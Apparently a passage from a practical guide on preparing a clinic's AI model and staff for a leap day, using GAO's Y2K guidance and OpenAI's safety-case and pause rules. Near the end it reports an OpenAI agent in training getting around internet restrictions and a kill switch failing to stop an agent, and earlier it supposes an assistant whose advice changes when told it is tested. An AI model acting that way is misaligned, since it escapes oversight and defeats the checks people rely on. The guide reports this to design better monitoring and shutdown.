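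This is good evidence that a failed test can stop a commercially important release. It is weaker evidence that the tests are reliable, because OpenAI designed them, set the pass mark and judged the results. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. A buyer would want to know how the successor scored on the tests that 6.1 failed.

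On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

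*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Once the team has written its case, someone else writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and separately estimating the risk. The team must reply, and then senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all the affected training.

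The proposal covers only reinforcement learning and not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers it far better than current practice but doubts that it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The clinic should do the same when its dose filter blocks a dangerous reply, because the assistant has still failed even though the patient is safe.

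OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It also said frontier training should have no live internet access.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed common standards that would require every company to show adequate safeguards before its models passed a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they did not specify who would enforce the standards. They also suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, and its chief scientist concedes that it is hard to compare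 them between laboratories.

The clinic can copy the dissent report with little effort by asking a colleague to spend a day arguing that the system will fail. It should also decide before testing how to treat unclear results. If the assistant's medical advice changes when it is told in a prompt that it is being tested, the auditor has neither a pass nor a failure for the leap day. The clinic should count that as a failure, though it could reasonably accept the risk if the question were about parking.

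### Preparing staff and a fallback

*Y2K Computing Challenge* (1999) was GAO's guide for federal agencies to the hours around midnight. GAO asked agencies to set up a team, plan for the most likely failures, rehearse the plan and then carry it out, with one or more command centres coordinating. Much of the guide is about people. Agencies had to settle leave and overtime early, arrange ways to reach every employee, and confirm that suppliers would be available. If all 200 clinics call the same supplier on the same morning, most will have to wait.

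The clinic can rehearse on an ordinary Tuesday in January by switching the assistant off without warning. Staff then find out whether the earlier guess of five minutes per message is realistic. If a reply takes eight minutes, 200 messages take almost 27 hours, and the clinic needs four people answering them instead of three.

The fallback must not have the same fault as the system it replaces, which rules out a second copy of the booking program. Staff can use a printed list of appointments instead, but somebody has to check it, because the program that prints it might already have put Tuesday's patients under Wednesday. Staff also need printed opening hours, prices and maximum doses, and a telephone line that does not go through the assistant.

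A fallback was useful on the leap day of 2000. Louisiana's system for checking patients' eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, did not recognise 29 February as a valid date and was out of service for about 10 hours. The state reported that other ways of checking were available, so no patient should have gone without care.

### Early warning from other time zones

The leap day starts at different times in different places. Suppose the clinic is in France and one of the other 200 is in Auckland, New Zealand, which is 12 hours ahead in February. The Auckland clinic will have finished its working day before the French one opens.

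Some computers use UTC instead of local time. GAO reports that an American system that warns airports of sudden wind changes failed at eight sites when 2000 began in UTC, while it was still the evening of 31 December in the United States. It was working again in about two hours, but severe weather in that time could have affected flights. The French clinic therefore has two midnights to watch, local midnight and UTC midnight an hour later.

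| Time in France | What happens | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 28 February, noon | 29 February begins in Auckland | Ask the supplier to watch for faults there |
| 6 p.m. | The French clinic has closed | Back up the records, then print and check the lists |
| 9 p.m. | The Auckland clinic opens | Auckland's staff read the first replies and report any failure |
| Tuesday 29 February, midnight | The local date changes | Book and cancel a test appointment |
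| 1 a.m. | The UTC date changes | Repeat the test, then start a fresh copy of the program |
| 8 a.m. | An hour before opening | Test the equipment, the network and a full booking, in that order |
| 9 a.m. | The French clinic opens | Staff approve each of the first 50 replies |

The 8 a.m. tests follow the order in GAO's example, from hardware to whole systems running on live data. Staff should repeat the midnight tests as 1 March begins.

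A day without problems in Auckland is good evidence about the shared software, including any part that runs on UTC, because the UTC date changes at 1 p.m. Auckland time. It provides no evidence about the French clinic's own price list or how the system handles questions in French.

The last row is a staged release. If a fault spoils one reply in ten, staff who read 50 replies have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one bad reply. If it spoils one in 100, the chance is about 39%, so they should keep reading samples all day.

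### When to switch the assistant off

In its guide, GAO told agencies to decide in advance how long a problem must last and how much it must affect operations before they call in the emergency teams. This makes sense for a service that causes harm when it stops, such as benefit payments.

Under OpenAI's August 2026 rule for its training runs, staff are expected to pause an activity if an alert suggests a serious security violation and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Requiring proof to continue suits the clinic's assistant better, because pausing it creates little work for staff. At 25 messages an hour, a half-hour pause leaves them 12 or 13 messages to handle, which takes about an hour.

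The clinic could adopt these rules:

- If one reply tells a patient who needs urgent care to stay at home, switch the assistant off for the rest of the day.
- If two of the first 50 replies fail any check, hold all replies until someone finds the cause.
- If the booking program gives a wrong date and nobody has corrected it within 30 minutes, move to the printed lists.

A written rule doesn't ensure that people act in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A shutdown switch can also fail. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, is reported as describing an incident in which a "kill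 switch" did not stop an agent.

The clinic should therefore name one person on each shift who may switch the assistant off without asking anyone. That person should switch it off during the rehearsal while a colleague times the shutdown and confirms that no more replies reach patients.

### Watching for silent errors

Thresholds help only with failures that somebody notices. A wrong answer may look normal, as PathLAN's false low-risk results did, so staff have to look for errors that raise no alarm.

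Every hour, staff can send the assistant a few test messages for which a clinician has already written down what a safe reply must contain. They can also compare the day's totals with those of ordinary Tuesdays. If the assistant normally tells 10 of every 200 patients to seek urgent care but tells only 2 of 200 on the leap day, staff should read the other replies at once, because a total that low would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

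Wrong dates may also come from outside the system. By mid-February 2000, 872 healthcare providers had sent Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. GAO reports that most came from providers that had not upgraded their systems. Medicare's contractors rightly returned the claims. The clinic's booking program, too, should reject a laboratory result dated 30 February and show it to a member of staff rather than guess the date.

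The clinic's staff should keep watching for faults after 29 February. GAO warned that hidden problems might appear days or months after the change of century. Staff should check the first bills that include the leap day, the risk scores on 31 December 2028, and the reminders for yearly check-ups due on 28 February 2029.
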